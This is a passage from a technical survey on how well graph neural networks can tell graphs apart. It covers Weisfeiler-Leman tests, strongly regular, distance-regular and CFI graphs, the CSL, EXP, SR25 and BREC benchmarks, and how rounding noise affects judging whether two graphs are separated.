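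*Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* (2023) cites the theorem of Cai, Fürer and Immerman that (k + 1)-FWL is strictly more powerful than k-FWL for every k ≥ 2, where k is the tuple size. So no fixed k is enough to distinguish all pairs of non-isomorphic graphs.

### Strongly regular graphs

The pair test separates many regular graphs because it counts common neighbours, so defeating it requires graphs in which these counts do not vary either. A strongly regular graph with parameters srg(n, k, λ, μ) has n nodes of degree k. Any two adjacent nodes have exactly λ common neighbours, and any two distinct non-adjacent nodes have exactly μ. (Here k is the degree, no longer the size of a tuple.) The definition excludes complete graphs and graphs without edges. The 5-cycle is an srg(5, 2, 0, 1). The 6-cycle is not strongly regular, because nodes at distance 2 have one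 common neighbour and opposite nodes have none.

The four parameters satisfy k(k − 1 − λ) = (n − 1 − k)μ, because both sides count the edges between the neighbours and the non-neighbours of a node x. Each of the k neighbours of x has k − 1 − λ neighbours that are neither x nor adjacent to x. Each of the n − 1 − k other nodes has μ neighbours in common with x.

3-WL cannot separate two strongly regular graphs with equal parameters. The proof repeats the argument for 1-WL on regular graphs, with pairs of nodes in place of single nodes, and shows that the three initial colours are already stable. For a pair (x, y), the table counts the nodes w other than x and y.

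| Colour of (x, y) | w adjacent to both | w adjacent to x only | w adjacent to y only | w adjacent to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same node | k | 0 | 0 | n − 1 − k |
| Adjacent | λ | k − 1 − λ | k − 1 − λ | n − 2k + λ |
| Non-adjacent | μ | k − μ | k − μ | n − 2 − 2k + μ |

For example, suppose x and y are adjacent. Of the k neighbours of x, one is y and λ are also neighbours of y, which leaves k − 1 − λ that are adjacent to x but not to y. When w is x or y, the entries it adds depend only on the colour of the pair (x, y).

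The four parameters and the pair's colour determine every count, so two pairs of the same colour receive the same new colour, whether they are in the same graph or in different graphs with equal parameters. The three colour classes therefore stay the same in every round. Both graphs have n pairs of the first colour, nk of the second and n(n − 1 − k) of the third, so the test never distinguishes them.

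Conversely, if 3-WL fails to separate a strongly regular graph from another graph, the two must have the same first-round counts, so the other graph is strongly regular with the same parameters. 3-WL therefore identifies a strongly regular graph exactly when no other graph has its parameters. For example, it identifies the Petersen graph, the only srg(10, 3, 0, 1), despite that graph's 120 automorphisms.

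Many parameter sets have several strongly regular graphs. For example, four graphs have parameters (28, 12, 6, 4) and fifteen have (25, 12, 5, 6). Pech (2014), in *On highly regular strongly regular graphs*, writes that strongly regular graphs are so abundant that a complete classification seems hopeless.

### The 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph

The standard pair consists of the only two strongly regular graphs with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2). Wang and Zhang call the pair the simplest case of strongly regular graphs with identical parameters. The sixteen squares of a 4×4 board can serve as the nodes of either graph.

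In the rook's graph, two squares are adjacent if they lie in the same row or column, so a chess rook could move between them. Each square has three neighbours in its row and three in its column. Two squares in the same row or column have the other two squares in that row or column as common neighbours. Two squares in different rows and columns are opposite corners of a rectangle, and their common neighbours are the other two corners.

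For the Shrikhande graph, the rows and columns of the board are numbered from 0 to 3 and wrap around, so 3 + 1 counts as 0. Square (i, j) is adjacent to (i ± 1, j) and (i, j ± 1), and along one diagonal to (i + 1, j + 1) and (i − 1, j − 1). For example, the neighbours of (0, 0) are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (3, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 3). In this order, each is adjacent to the next and the last to the first, with no other edges among them, so they form a 6-cycle. The adjacency rule is the same at every square, so every neighbourhood is a 6-cycle.

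| | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes, edges | 16, 48 | 16, 48 |
| Triangles | 32 | 32 |
| Eigenvalues | 6 once, 2 six times, −2 nine times | the same |
| Edges among a node's six neighbours | two separate triangles | a 6-cycle |
| 4-cliques | 8 | 0 |
| Automorphisms | 1,152 | 192 |

The parameters alone determine the first three rows. Each of the 48 edges lies in λ = 2 triangles, and each triangle has three edges, which gives 48 × 2 / 3 = 32. For the eigenvalues, let A be the adjacency matrix, I the identity matrix and J the matrix of ones. The entries of A² count the walks of length two, so

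A² = kI + λA + μ(J − I − A)

for every strongly regular graph. With the parameters (16, 6, 2, 2) this becomes A² = 4I + 2J. The vector of ones has eigenvalue 6, and on vectors whose entries sum to zero J vanishes, so every other eigenvalue has square 4. The diagonal of A consists of zeros, hence the eigenvalues sum to zero, which leaves only six values of 2 and nine of −2. A method that uses only the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix therefore fails on this pair, as does one that counts closed walks of any length.

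The first difference is that each node's neighbours form two triangles in one graph and a 6-cycle in the other. Two triangles and a 6-cycle are the smallest pair of graphs that 1-WL cannot separate, so cutting out each node's neighbourhood and running message passing on it would not help by itself.

A 4-clique consists of a node and a triangle among its neighbours. In the Shrikhande graph, each node's neighbours form a 6-cycle, which contains no triangle, so the graph has no 4-cliques. The rook's graph has eight, which are its four rows and four columns. 3-WL cannot distinguish the two graphs, so it cannot count 4-cliques, as Yang notes, although it counts triangles in its first round.

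Both graphs are vertex-transitive, but only the rook's graph has automorphisms that carry any non-adjacent pair to any other. The Shrikhande graph has two kinds of non-adjacent pair. The common neighbours of (0, 0) and (2, 0) are (1, 0) and (3, 0), which are not adjacent, while the common neighbours of (0, 0) and (1, 2) are (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are adjacent. No automorphism can map a pair of one kind to a pair of the other, but 3-WL gives both kinds the same colour, just as 1-WL gives all nodes of the Frucht graph the same colour.

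### Distance-regular graphs

In a connected strongly regular graph, two non-adjacent nodes always have a common neighbour, so the diameter is 2. Distance-regular graphs extend strong regularity to larger diameters. In such a graph, the number of nodes at distance i from x and at distance j from y depends only on i, j and the distance between x and y. A connected graph of diameter 2 is distance-regular exactly when it is strongly regular. The 6-cycle and the cube are distance-regular with diameter 3.

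3-WL fails on distance-regular graphs for the same reason. If we colour each pair of vertices by its distance, then by definition the colours determine all the counts in the next round, so the colouring is stable. The test starts from a coarser colouring and can never split the pairs more finely than a stable one. It therefore cannot separate two distance-regular graphs of the same size with identical counts.

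One can build an example from the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. Stacking four copies of the rook's graph and joining every two nodes in the same vertical column gives the graph of a rook on a 4×4×4 board, with 64 nodes of degree 9 and diameter 3. A second stack is built the same way from four copies of the Shrikhande graph. In both stacks, the distance between two nodes is the distance within a layer, plus one if the layers differ. The rook's and Shrikhande graphs agree in all counts of nodes by distance, so the two stacks do too, and 3-WL cannot separate them. The first stack has 48 cliques of four nodes, one for each line of the board, while the second has only the 16 vertical ones.

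Wang and Zhang remark that the way families of regular graphs contain one another does not match how hard they are to distinguish. Connected strongly regular graphs are a special case of distance-regular graphs, but distance-regular graphs are no easier for 3-WL to distinguish.

### The 4-vertex condition

The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph differ in a pattern of only four nodes. A stricter requirement, the t-vertex condition, can rule out such differences. A graph satisfies it if, for every pattern of t nodes with two marked nodes, the number of copies whose marked nodes fall on two nodes x and y depends only on whether x and y are adjacent. *Strongly regular graphs satisfying the 4-vertex condition* (Brouwer, Ihringer and Kantor, 2021) describes the resulting hierarchy. Apart from complete and edgeless graphs, the 3-vertex condition holds exactly for the strongly regular graphs.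 When t equals the number of nodes, the condition holds exactly for the rank 3 graphs, whose automorphisms carry any node to any node, any adjacent pair to any adjacent pair and any non-adjacent pair to any non-adjacent pair.

Pech's definition also allows x = y, which makes the 2-vertex condition the same as ordinary regularity. According to *Strongly regular graphs with the 7-vertex condition* (2014), this extra case is redundant for regular graphs when t is larger.

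For t = 4, a criterion due to Sims makes the condition easy to check. A strongly regular graph satisfies it if and only if the common neighbours of two adjacent nodes always have the same number α of edges among them, and those of two non-adjacent nodes always have the same number β. The two numbers then satisfy

k( λ(λ − 1)/2 − α ) = β(n − k − 1)

In the rook's graph, the two common neighbours of adjacent squares are adjacent to each other, so α = 1. The common neighbours of non-adjacent squares are opposite corners of a rectangle, which are not adjacent, so β = 0. Both sides of the equation are then zero. In the Shrikhande graph, the common neighbours of adjacent nodes are never adjacent, so α = 0 and the left side is 6. The equation then gives β = 6/9, but β must be a whole number, so the graph fails the condition. Of the nine nodes not adjacent to (0, 0), six share two adjacent neighbours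 with it and three share two non-adjacent ones, which gives the average of 6/9.

Some tests stronger than 3-WL also fail to distinguish two non-isomorphic graphs that satisfy the 4-vertex condition and agree in all parameters, including α. For example, a test could start with pair colours that also record all four-node patterns around each pair. These patterns are the same for all adjacent pairs and the same for all non-adjacent pairs, so the test still has only three colours and fails as before.

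The smallest such graphs that are not rank 3 have 36 nodes. Brouwer and colleagues list three, all with parameters (36, 14, 4, 6), α = 0 and β = 4, so both sides of Sims's equation equal 84. They also prove that at least ⌊v^(1/6)⌋! strongly regular graphs with at most v nodes satisfy the condition. For v = 1,000,000, that is at least 10!, or about 3.6 million graphs, though Pech calls the known examples very rare.

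The 4-vertex condition concerns pairs and does not by itself guarantee that 4-WL fails, because 4-WL can colour triples. The relevant property for 4-WL is 3-isoregularity. Pech calls a graph k-isoregular if the number of common neighbours of any set of at most k nodes depends only on which of these nodes are adjacent to each other. Strongly regular graphs are the case k = 2. In a 3-isoregular graph, these numbers determine how many nodes are adjacent to exactly the chosen members of a triple, so the initial colours of triples are stable. 4-WL therefore cannot distinguish two non-isomorphic 3-isoregular graphs if these numbers are the same for both.

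Raising k further soon stops helping, because every finite 5-isoregular graph is homogeneous. This means that every isomorphism between two of its induced subgraphs extends to an automorphism of the whole graph. Defeating tests on larger tuples therefore requires a different construction.

### CFI graphs

Cai, Fürer and Immerman found a method that produces hard pairs for every level of the hierarchy. It starts from a connected graph, the backbone, and hides a single reversed connection in a larger graph built from it. A compact version has two rules:

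1. For each node v of the backbone, create one new node (v, S) for every set S that contains an even number of the edges at v. These new nodes form the group of v.
2. For each backbone edge e between v and w, make (v, S) and (w, T) adjacent if e belongs to both S and T or to neither.

The second graph of the pair uses the opposite rule for one backbone edge e, called the twist: (v, S) and (w, T) are adjacent if e belongs to exactly one of S and T.

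If the backbone is a triangle, each of its nodes has two edges, and the even sets are the empty set and the set of both, so the construction creates six nodes. Without a twist, the three empty sets form one triangle and the three full sets form another. The twist crosses the connections at one place and turns the two triangles into a 6-cycle.

If the backbone is K4, the complete graph on four nodes, each node has three edges and four even sets. Both resulting graphs have 16 nodes of degree 6, and counting common neighbours shows that they are strongly regular with λ = μ = 2. They are the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which can be distinguished by their 4-cliques. Nodes in the same group are never adjacent, so a 4-clique contains one node from each group. Without a twist, the four sets in a 4-clique agree on every edge and form a subgraph of K4 in which every node has even degree.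 There are eight such subgraphs (the empty one, four triangles and three 4-cycles), so the untwisted graph has eight 4-cliques and is the rook's graph. With the twist, a 4-clique would need one edge to belong to exactly one of the four sets and every other edge to belong to two or none. The sizes of the sets would then add up to an odd number, which is impossible because each set has even size. The twisted graph therefore has no 4-clique and is the Shrikhande graph.

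A weak test fails on CFI graphs because the twist has no fixed location. If e and f are two edges at a backbone node v, we can rename the nodes in v's group by switching whether each node's set contains e and whether it contains f. Every set keeps an even size, but the rules for e and f are both reversed, so if e was the twist, f is now the twist. Repeating this step can move the twist to any edge of the backbone without changing the graph. A test that compares only a few nodes at a time detects no difference near them, since the twist could always be elsewhere. To detect the twist, the test has to handle enough nodes at once that the twist cannot be moved away from them, and this takes more nodes when the backbone is more densely connected. Yang uses a parity construction of this kind over K5 to produce graphs that 4-WL cannot separate.

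CFI graphs grow quickly with the level of WL that cannot distinguish them. Under the two rules above, K5 already gives a graph with 40 nodes of degree 16. Wang and Zhang used backbones with three to seven nodes to generate CFI pairs for BREC, whose graphs have up to 198 nodes. These include pairs that 1-WL, 3-WL and 4-WL cannot distinguish. A CFI graph is regular if its backbone is regular, but otherwise it may not be.

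### Almost all regular graphs are easy for 3-WL

These families are exceptions even among regular graphs. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, recalls a theorem that "2-WL" identifies almost all d-regular graphs for every degree d, meaning that the proportion identified approaches 1 as the number of nodes grows. Here "2-WL" must be the mathematicians' name for the test on pairs of nodes that graph-learning papers call 3-WL, although Zopf uses the graph-learning names elsewhere in the paper. The theorem would be false for the test that graph-learning papers call 2-WL, the oblivious version, because it is no stronger than 1-WL.

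The result fits with the theorem of Isaev and colleagues that marking one node is enough for 1-WL to identify a typical regular graph. In each round of the pair test, the new colour of a pair (x, y) records the colours c(x, w) of all neighbours w of y. For a fixed x, this includes everything 1-WL would record at y if x were marked. The pair test therefore does at least as well as 1-WL with a mark on x, for every x at once. It follows that 3-WL identifies almost all of the regular graphs that the theorem covers.

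Marking one vertex of a strongly regular graph helps 1-WL very little. If we mark a square of the rook's graph, 1-WL gives one colour to the marked square, another to its six neighbours and a third to the other nine squares. Each of the six is adjacent to the marked square, two others of the six and three of the nine. Each of the nine is adjacent to two of the six and four others of the nine. The colouring is therefore stable. The Shrikhande graph has the same numbers, so 1-WL still cannot distinguish the two graphs when one vertex is marked in each.

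For any fixed degree, connected strongly regular graphs are also limited in size. Since their diameter is 2, a node of degree k can reach at most k + k(k − 1) others, so the graph has at most k² + 1 nodes. A connected strongly regular graph of degree 6 therefore has at most 37 nodes, while regular graphs of degree 6 can be arbitrarily large. A random sample of regular graphs would almost never contain a pair that 3-WL cannot distinguish, so researchers take such pairs from catalogues or construct them algebraically.

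## The test sets: CSL, EXP, SR25 and BREC

Three collections of hard graphs, CSL, EXP and SR25, came into wide use around 2020. A fourth, BREC, followed in 2023 to address their shortcomings. In all four, 1-WL cannot distinguish the graphs that a model has to separate, so a plain message-passing network does no better than guessing. The table's count of essentially different graphs comes from Wang and Zhang and excludes renumbered copies and padding.

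| Set | Graphs | Essentially different | Nodes | Guessing | Plain message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 150 | 10 | 41 | 10% | 10% |
| EXP | 1,200 | 6 | 33–73 | 50% | 50% |
| SR25 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| BREC | 800 | 800 | 6–198 | no classes to guess | 0% |

### CSL: rings with skip links

CSL stands for circulant skip links. *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) builds each CSL graph by connecting M nodes in a ring, then joining nodes that are R steps apart, where R is the skip length. Each node has two neighbours one step away and two R steps away, so the graph is regular of degree 4.

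On a ring of ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, skips of 2 and 3 give the following graphs.

| | Skip 2 | Skip 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of node 0 | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 7, 9 |
| Edges among these neighbours | 1–2, 8–9, 9–1 | none |
| Edges in the graph | 20 | 20 |
| Triangles in the graph | 10 | 0 |

With skip 3, every edge joins an even-numbered node to an odd-numbered one, so the graph is bipartite and has no triangles. With skip 2, any three consecutive nodes form a triangle. Message passing does not detect this difference because both graphs have ten nodes, all of degree 4.

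Murphy and colleagues' definition technically excludes the first graph, because it requires M and R to have no common factor. They draw the skip links by jumping R steps at a time from node 0, and jumps of 2 on a ring of ten never reach an odd node. *Improving Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) joins any two nodes that are 1 or R steps apart, which works for every ring.

The CSL test set uses a ring of 41 nodes and the skip lengths 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 16. The list has gaps because different skip lengths can produce the same graph. For example, multiplying every node's number by 20 and keeping the remainder after division by 41 turns the ring with skip 2 into the ring with skip 20. Nodes that were one step apart are now 20 steps apart, and nodes that were two steps apart are now 40 steps apart, which on this ring is one step in the other direction. The skip lengths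 from 2 to 20 form nine such pairs, and 9 is its own partner, which leaves ten graphs. According to Murphy and colleagues, 41 is the smallest ring size that yields ten.

The CSL test set contains 15 copies of each graph with differently numbered nodes, and models must predict the skip length. GIN gave all 150 graphs the same output, so it always predicted the same class and scored 10.0% in each of five rounds of cross-validation. The model introduced with CSL, which gives the nodes identifiers in random order and runs GIN on the result, averaged 37.6%, with rounds ranging from 10.0% to 53.3%.

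The 15 copies matter only for models like this one, whose output depends on how the nodes are numbered. For a network that ignores the numbering, the copies are 15 identical inputs, and *Improving Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* calls training on them pointless. Such a network is trained and tested on the same ten graphs, so its score is not evidence that it generalises.

### EXP: logical formulas as graphs

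In EXP, each graph encodes a logical formula, and the model has to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. The formulas, introduced in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020), are made of clauses such as "not a, or b". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. The graph has two adjacent nodes for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation. Each clause also has a node, with edges to the nodes for the variables and negations it contains. Node features mark which nodes represent clauses.

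The smallest pair of formulas has four variables, a, b, c and d. Since "not a, or b" means that a implies b, four clauses can form a loop in which a implies b, b implies c, c implies d and d implies a. All four variables must then have the same value. Four more clauses require a and d to differ, and b and c to differ, so the first formula is unsatisfiable. The second formula keeps the last four clauses but splits the loop in two, so that a and b imply each other, and so do c and d. Setting a and b to true and c and d to false satisfies it.

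In both graphs, every term is adjacent to its own negation and to two clauses, and every clause is adjacent to two terms. The division into terms and clauses is therefore equitable, and 1-WL cannot separate the graphs. They are not regular, since terms have degree 3 and clauses degree 2. But the idea is the same as with the 6-cycle and the two triangles, where one graph is a single loop and the other is two loops of half the length.

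Abboud and colleagues use cores with four, six or eight variables, which gives three essentially different pairs. They produced 600 pairs from these by adding random satisfiable formulas. The added formula is the same in both graphs of a pair and shares no variables with the core. It makes learning harder without affecting the answer.

A graph convolutional network always scores 50% on EXP because it must classify both graphs of a pair alike. The same network scored between 96.6% and 98.0% with random numbers as starting features. A network that works on all triples of nodes scored 99.7%. PPGN, which can in theory match the pair test, scored 50.0% even after extensive training. Abboud and colleagues suspect that it had too few examples to learn the functions it needed. A score of 50% on EXP therefore does not prove that an architecture lacks expressive power.

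CEXP is a mixed version of EXP in which extra edges let 1-WL distinguish the graphs in half of the pairs. On this easier half, the network with purely random features did not reach 60% accuracy, while networks that kept some of the original features were nearly perfect. Using only random features can therefore make easy pairs harder to learn, even though it helps with the hard ones.

Papers that use EXP often follow Abboud and colleagues in describing it as requiring 2-WL, the mathematicians' name for 3-WL. *PlanE* (2023), which tests a network for planar graphs, is one example.

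### SR25: fifteen strongly regular graphs

SR25 consists of the fifteen strongly regular graphs with parameters (25, 12, 5, 6). Each graph is its own class, and the task is to give each one a different output. Guessing scores one in fifteen, or 6.67%. Because each class has only one member, models train and test on the same fifteen graphs.

3-WL cannot separate the SR25 graphs, so every network bounded by 3-WL scores 6.67%, including plain message passing and most of the stronger designs. Wang and Zhang report that most methods get this score, while some that partly surpass 3-WL score 100%.

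### Why the older sets give all-or-nothing scores

If a network ignores node numbering, uses no randomness and produces g different outputs on the fifteen graphs of SR25, its accuracy is at most g/15, because it can assign only one class to each output. The same reasoning gives a limit of g/10 for CSL. Intermediate scores are possible but rare, because the graphs in each set all come from a single recipe with fixed parameters, and a network that separates one pair usually separates the others too. On CSL, GIN scores 10%, and Wang and Zhang report that many recent models come close to 100%.

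Wang and Zhang call this a lack of granularity. An architecture strictly between 1-WL and 3-WL in power and one exactly as powerful as 3-WL can both score 100% on CSL, 100% on EXP and 6.67% on SR25, so the three sets together don't show which is stronger.

They also complain that CSL and EXP are too easy, since most recent models solve them almost perfectly. They extend this complaint to SR25, where it fits less well, because by their own account 3-WL cannot distinguish its graphs. SR25's weakness is that it contains nothing easier. Finally, they complain that the sets are too small. Only 31 of the 1,365 graphs in the three sets differ in a relevant way, so a model could pass or fail because of a peculiarity of one construction.

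### What BREC contains

BREC has 400 pairs of graphs, and no graph appears in two pairs. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs that 3-WL separates.

| Part | Pairs | Nodes | Origin | 3-WL separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 10 | search of all ten-node graphs, regular ones excluded | 60 |
| Simple regular | 50 | 6–10 | search of small regular graphs | 50 |
| Strongly regular | 50 | 16–35 | catalogues in Glasgow and Canberra | 0 |
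| 4-vertex condition | 20 | not stated | Ihringer's online list | 0 |
| Distance-regular | 20 | not stated | online catalogue | 0 |
| Extension | 100 | mostly 10 | graphs that defeat slightly stronger tests | 100 |
| CFI | 100 | up to 198 | construction from small backbones | 60 |

The four middle kinds make up the 140 regular pairs. The two graphs in a regular pair always have the same parameters, but unlike in CSL and SR25, the parameters vary from pair to pair. Wang and Zhang drew the simple regular and strongly regular pairs from graphs of the sizes in the table. They took the 20 simplest pairs they could find of each of the other two kinds, graphs that satisfy the 4-vertex condition and distance-regular graphs.

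The extension pairs cover the range of difficulty between 1-WL and 3-WL. Wang and Zhang took the ten-node graphs that 1-WL confuses and gave the test extra information, such as how many small patterns of each kind contain a given node. With patterns of up to three nodes, the test still could not identify 4,612 graphs, and with patterns of up to four nodes, it could not identify 1,132. Most of the extension pairs come from graphs that remained unidentified after such additions. Five others consist of regular graphs with one extra virtual node. Of the CFI pairs, 60 are indistinguishable by 1-WL, 20 by 3-WL and 20 by 4-WL.

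For BREC, Wang and Zhang train a separate network on each of the 400 pairs of graphs to push its two outputs apart, then use a statistical test to check whether the outputs really differ. The score is the share of pairs that pass, and a plain message-passing network passes none. Wang and Zhang don't use classes because factors other than expressive power would influence the score in an 800-way classification, and only certain graphs encode the formulas needed for labels like those of EXP.

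The 23 methods tested on BREC scored between 19.8% and 74.5%, with many values in between, whereas on the older sets methods mostly separate everything or nothing. But the total score depends on how many pairs of each kind the designers included. A method that separates everything except the CFI graphs scores 75%, while 3-WL, which separates 60 of the CFI pairs but only the simple regular ones among the 140 regular pairs, scores 67.5%. If there were twice as many CFI pairs, with the same mix of difficulty, 3-WL would lead by 66% to 60%. The scores for the separate parts are therefore more informative than the total.

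### Why the graphs are small

Complete lists exist only for small graphs. Wang and Zhang could run 1-WL on every graph with ten nodes, so BREC's basic pairs are a random sample of all pairs of irregular ten-node graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish. For larger graphs, researchers have to rely on special families.

We also know the exact answer for catalogued graphs, which can expose mistakes in published results. *Motif-based filtrations for persistent homology* (Vila-Miñana, Jankowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method called the egonet distance separates 93% of the pairs of strongly regular graphs with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2). But only two graphs have these parameters, the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, so there is only one pair and the rate must be 0% or 100%. The method describes each node by its degree, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are adjacent, and the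 extent to which the edges around it stay within its neighbourhood. The four parameters fix all three numbers, so the correct rate is 0%.

Small graphs also make it practical to test models that need a lot of memory or time. Abboud and colleagues calculate that a network with a vector of 64 numbers for each node stores 3,200 numbers for a graph of 50 nodes, while a network with such a vector for each set of three nodes stores 1,254,400. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the second network would store more than ten billion. Even on BREC, one model that Wang and Zhang tested took about 52 hours, and for several others they left out the 4-vertex graphs and the hardest CFI graphs to save time or memory.

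A researcher can check a failure on a small pair by hand and use the pair in a proof. In *Enhancing the Utility of Higher-Order Information in Relational Learning*, Pellegrin, Fesser and Weber (2025) use BREC's first basic pair to prove that certain extra node features take message passing beyond 1-WL. The proof needs only one pair that the features distinguish and 1-WL does not. They also use the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph to show that one version of a feature, a discrete form of curvature, adds nothing on that pair. It assigns each edge 4 minus the sum of the degrees of its two ends. Every node in both graphs has degree 6, so every edge gets −8.

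Small graphs also occur in practice. Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* that several standard datasets of molecules and social networks have graphs averaging only 13 to 20 nodes. But small graphs favour methods that examine each node's surroundings, because the nodes within two steps of a given node often make up an entire ten-node graph. Wang and Zhang found that methods limited to these surroundings did very well on the small graphs and failed on all the larger CFI graphs.

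### Properties instead of pairs

Testing a network on a pair of non-isomorphic graphs can show that it gives them different outputs, but not whether it can learn a rule from examples and apply it to new graphs. To test this kind of learning, Che and colleagues built 352 datasets, each with at least 10,000 graphs of 5 to 30 nodes.

The datasets cover 16 properties of directed graphs, in which each edge has a direction and may lead from a node back to itself. One is surjectivity, meaning that every node has an incoming edge. Another is being a total order, meaning that the edges rank all the nodes in a single sequence. Random sampling would almost never produce some of these graphs. For example, only 120 of the 33.5 million directed graphs on five nodes are total orders. Che and colleagues therefore used Alloy, a program that generates graphs from a logical description.

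Each property has two datasets at each of eleven graph sizes. The first contains graphs with the property and random graphs without it. The second pairs each graph that has the property with one that lacks it and differs by only one or two edges. Networks are trained on the smallest size and tested on the ten larger ones.

Che and colleagues compared nine readouts on top of the same message-passing network, which also received counts of the cycles through each node. The results depended heavily on the type of dataset:

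- With random graphs in both training and testing, most readouts scored highly, even on larger graphs.
- With close partners in both, nearly all readouts recognised surjectivity almost perfectly, but all nine stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, on total orders.
- With random graphs in training and close partners in testing, scores on surjectivity and similar properties also fell to around 50%.

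The networks had enough expressive power for surjectivity, since they learned it from the close partners. They must have learned a cruder rule from the random graphs that happened to work there. Isomorphism pairs could not have shown this, because a pair gives a network no rule to learn.

Wang and Zhang warn of the same problem in tests where networks count patterns in ordinary graphs, because a network can succeed by using another quantity that correlates with the count. The close partners make such shortcuts harder. However, Che and colleagues did not select graphs that 1-WL confuses, so a high score on their datasets does not show that a network can distinguish graphs that 1-WL cannot.

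### Whole families of regular graphs

Vila-Miñana and colleagues keep the isomorphism test but apply it to whole families of graphs as well as to BREC. They use regular graphs of degree 3 with 6 to 14 nodes, strongly regular graphs with 16 to 40 nodes, and minimal Cayley graphs with 12 to 63 nodes. The nodes of a Cayley graph are the elements of a group, and its edges correspond to multiplication by chosen generators. The graph is minimal if all of these generators are needed to generate the group. The CSL graphs are also Cayley graphs, but they are not minimal, because single steps around the ring already reach every node.

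Their methods, which are not neural networks, give each edge a weight, add the edges to an empty graph in order of weight, and record when connected pieces and cycles appear and disappear. Two graphs count as different if their records differ.

Testing a method on several families of graphs shows where it fails and often why. Weights based on betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths run through an edge, separated all pairs of degree-3 graphs and all pairs of minimal Cayley graphs. On the strongly regular graphs with parameters (29, 14, 6, 7), they separated only 77% of pairs, even when the method also recorded cliques. The four parameters determine the betweenness of an edge, so all edges have the same weight and only the cliques can distinguish the graphs. Weights based on the number of triangles, squares and pentagons at each edge separated every pair of strongly regular graphs,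 but only 3% of BREC's CFI pairs.

The fifteen graphs of SR25 form 105 pairs, and counting the pairs a method separates gives a finer scale than a fifteen-way classification. Most of the weights in the study separated 90% of the pairs, and those based on pentagons separated all of them. These percentages are not comparable with classification accuracy, because a method that separates most pairs may still confuse several graphs with one another.

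Vila-Miñana and colleagues added two tests that don't use isomorphism pairs. In the first, they predicted properties of molecular graphs from a standard dataset, such as the diameter and the length of the shortest cycle, to check whether a description contains usable information about real graphs. In the second, they removed or rewired edges of 100-node random graphs one at a time and measured how much the description changed. The weights based on short cycles changed sharply after the first few edits, while weights based on degrees often changed gradually.

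## How a test decides that a model separates two graphs

In exact arithmetic, a test could check whether a model separates two graphs by running it on both and comparing the outputs. On a computer, rounding errors can make the outputs differ even when the model cannot separate the graphs, so a test needs a rule for telling real differences from rounding. The choice of rule can change a model's score on BREC by more than a hundred pairs.

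### Rounding errors that look like differences

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order in which they add terms can change the sum. In double precision, which keeps about sixteen digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues added up lists of random numbers before and after shuffling them (*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, 2024). The sum of 100 numbers changed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the sum of a million by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³. On graphics processors, where many additions run in parallel and finish in no fixed order, the same program can return different sums for the same input.

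A graph neural network typically adds vectors in the order the computer stores the nodes, so renumbering a graph's nodes can change the output. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) points out that isomorphic graphs may then get different outputs, which using multisets was meant to prevent. The paper's theoretical model avoids this by adding numbers in increasing order, so the sum depends only on the multiset.

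Plain message passing on a regular graph is largely unaffected by the problem, because all neighbours have the same vector and the order of identical numbers makes no difference. Stronger networks, which most need testing, give different nodes different values, so their outputs fluctuate.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Researchers used to pick a small threshold, such as 0.0001, and count two graphs as separated if the model's outputs for them differed by more than that. Wang and Zhang tried this rule on BREC's 400 pairs and on 400 pairs in which one graph is a renumbered copy of the other, so any separation is an error. The table's last column gives the number of BREC pairs that pass the statistical test they use instead.

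| Model | Threshold 0.0001: BREC pairs | Threshold 0.0001: identical pairs | Threshold 0.1: BREC pairs | Threshold 0.1: identical pairs | BREC's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | 392 | 189 | 339 | 107 | 233 |
| DE+NGNN | 400 | 214 | 297 | 75 | 231 |
| DS-GNN | 241 | 88 | 223 | 19 | 222 |
| δ-k-LGNN | 209 | 0 | 131 | 0 | 216 |
| Graphormer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79 |

No single threshold works for both PPGN and Graphormer. At a threshold of 0.0001, PPGN appears to separate 392 of the BREC pairs, but also 189 of the pairs of identical graphs. PPGN is at most as powerful as 3-WL, which separates 270 BREC pairs, so at least 122 of the 392 successes are false. Raising the threshold to 0.1 still leaves at least 69 false successes. But the real differences between Graphormer's outputs are so small that even a threshold of 0.0001 misses all of them.

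Wang and Zhang also tried to derive the threshold from the fluctuations themselves. If a model's threshold is the largest distance it produces between two copies of any graph, one unstable graph can set the threshold too high for every pair, and PPGN's score falls to 0. If each pair gets its own threshold, equal to the distance between two copies of the same graph, PPGN scores 315, which is again too high. For a pair that the model cannot separate, both distances are random draws from the same noise, so the distance between the two graphs exceeds the threshold about half the time. If PPGN separates 233 pairs and half of the other 167 pass by chance, the total should be about 316.

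### BREC's training and test

Wang and Zhang train a network f to push its outputs for two graphs G and H apart. Their loss is the cosine of the angle between the two output vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative. The loss is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so the network cannot reduce the loss by multiplying its outputs by a large number, which would also enlarge the rounding errors. If an architecture cannot separate the pair, the cosine is 1 for all parameters and training cannot reduce the loss. If it can, about 20 passes are usually enough.

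The test then has five steps:

1. Renumber each graph at random 32 times and run the trained network on all 64 copies. Each output is a vector of 16 numbers.
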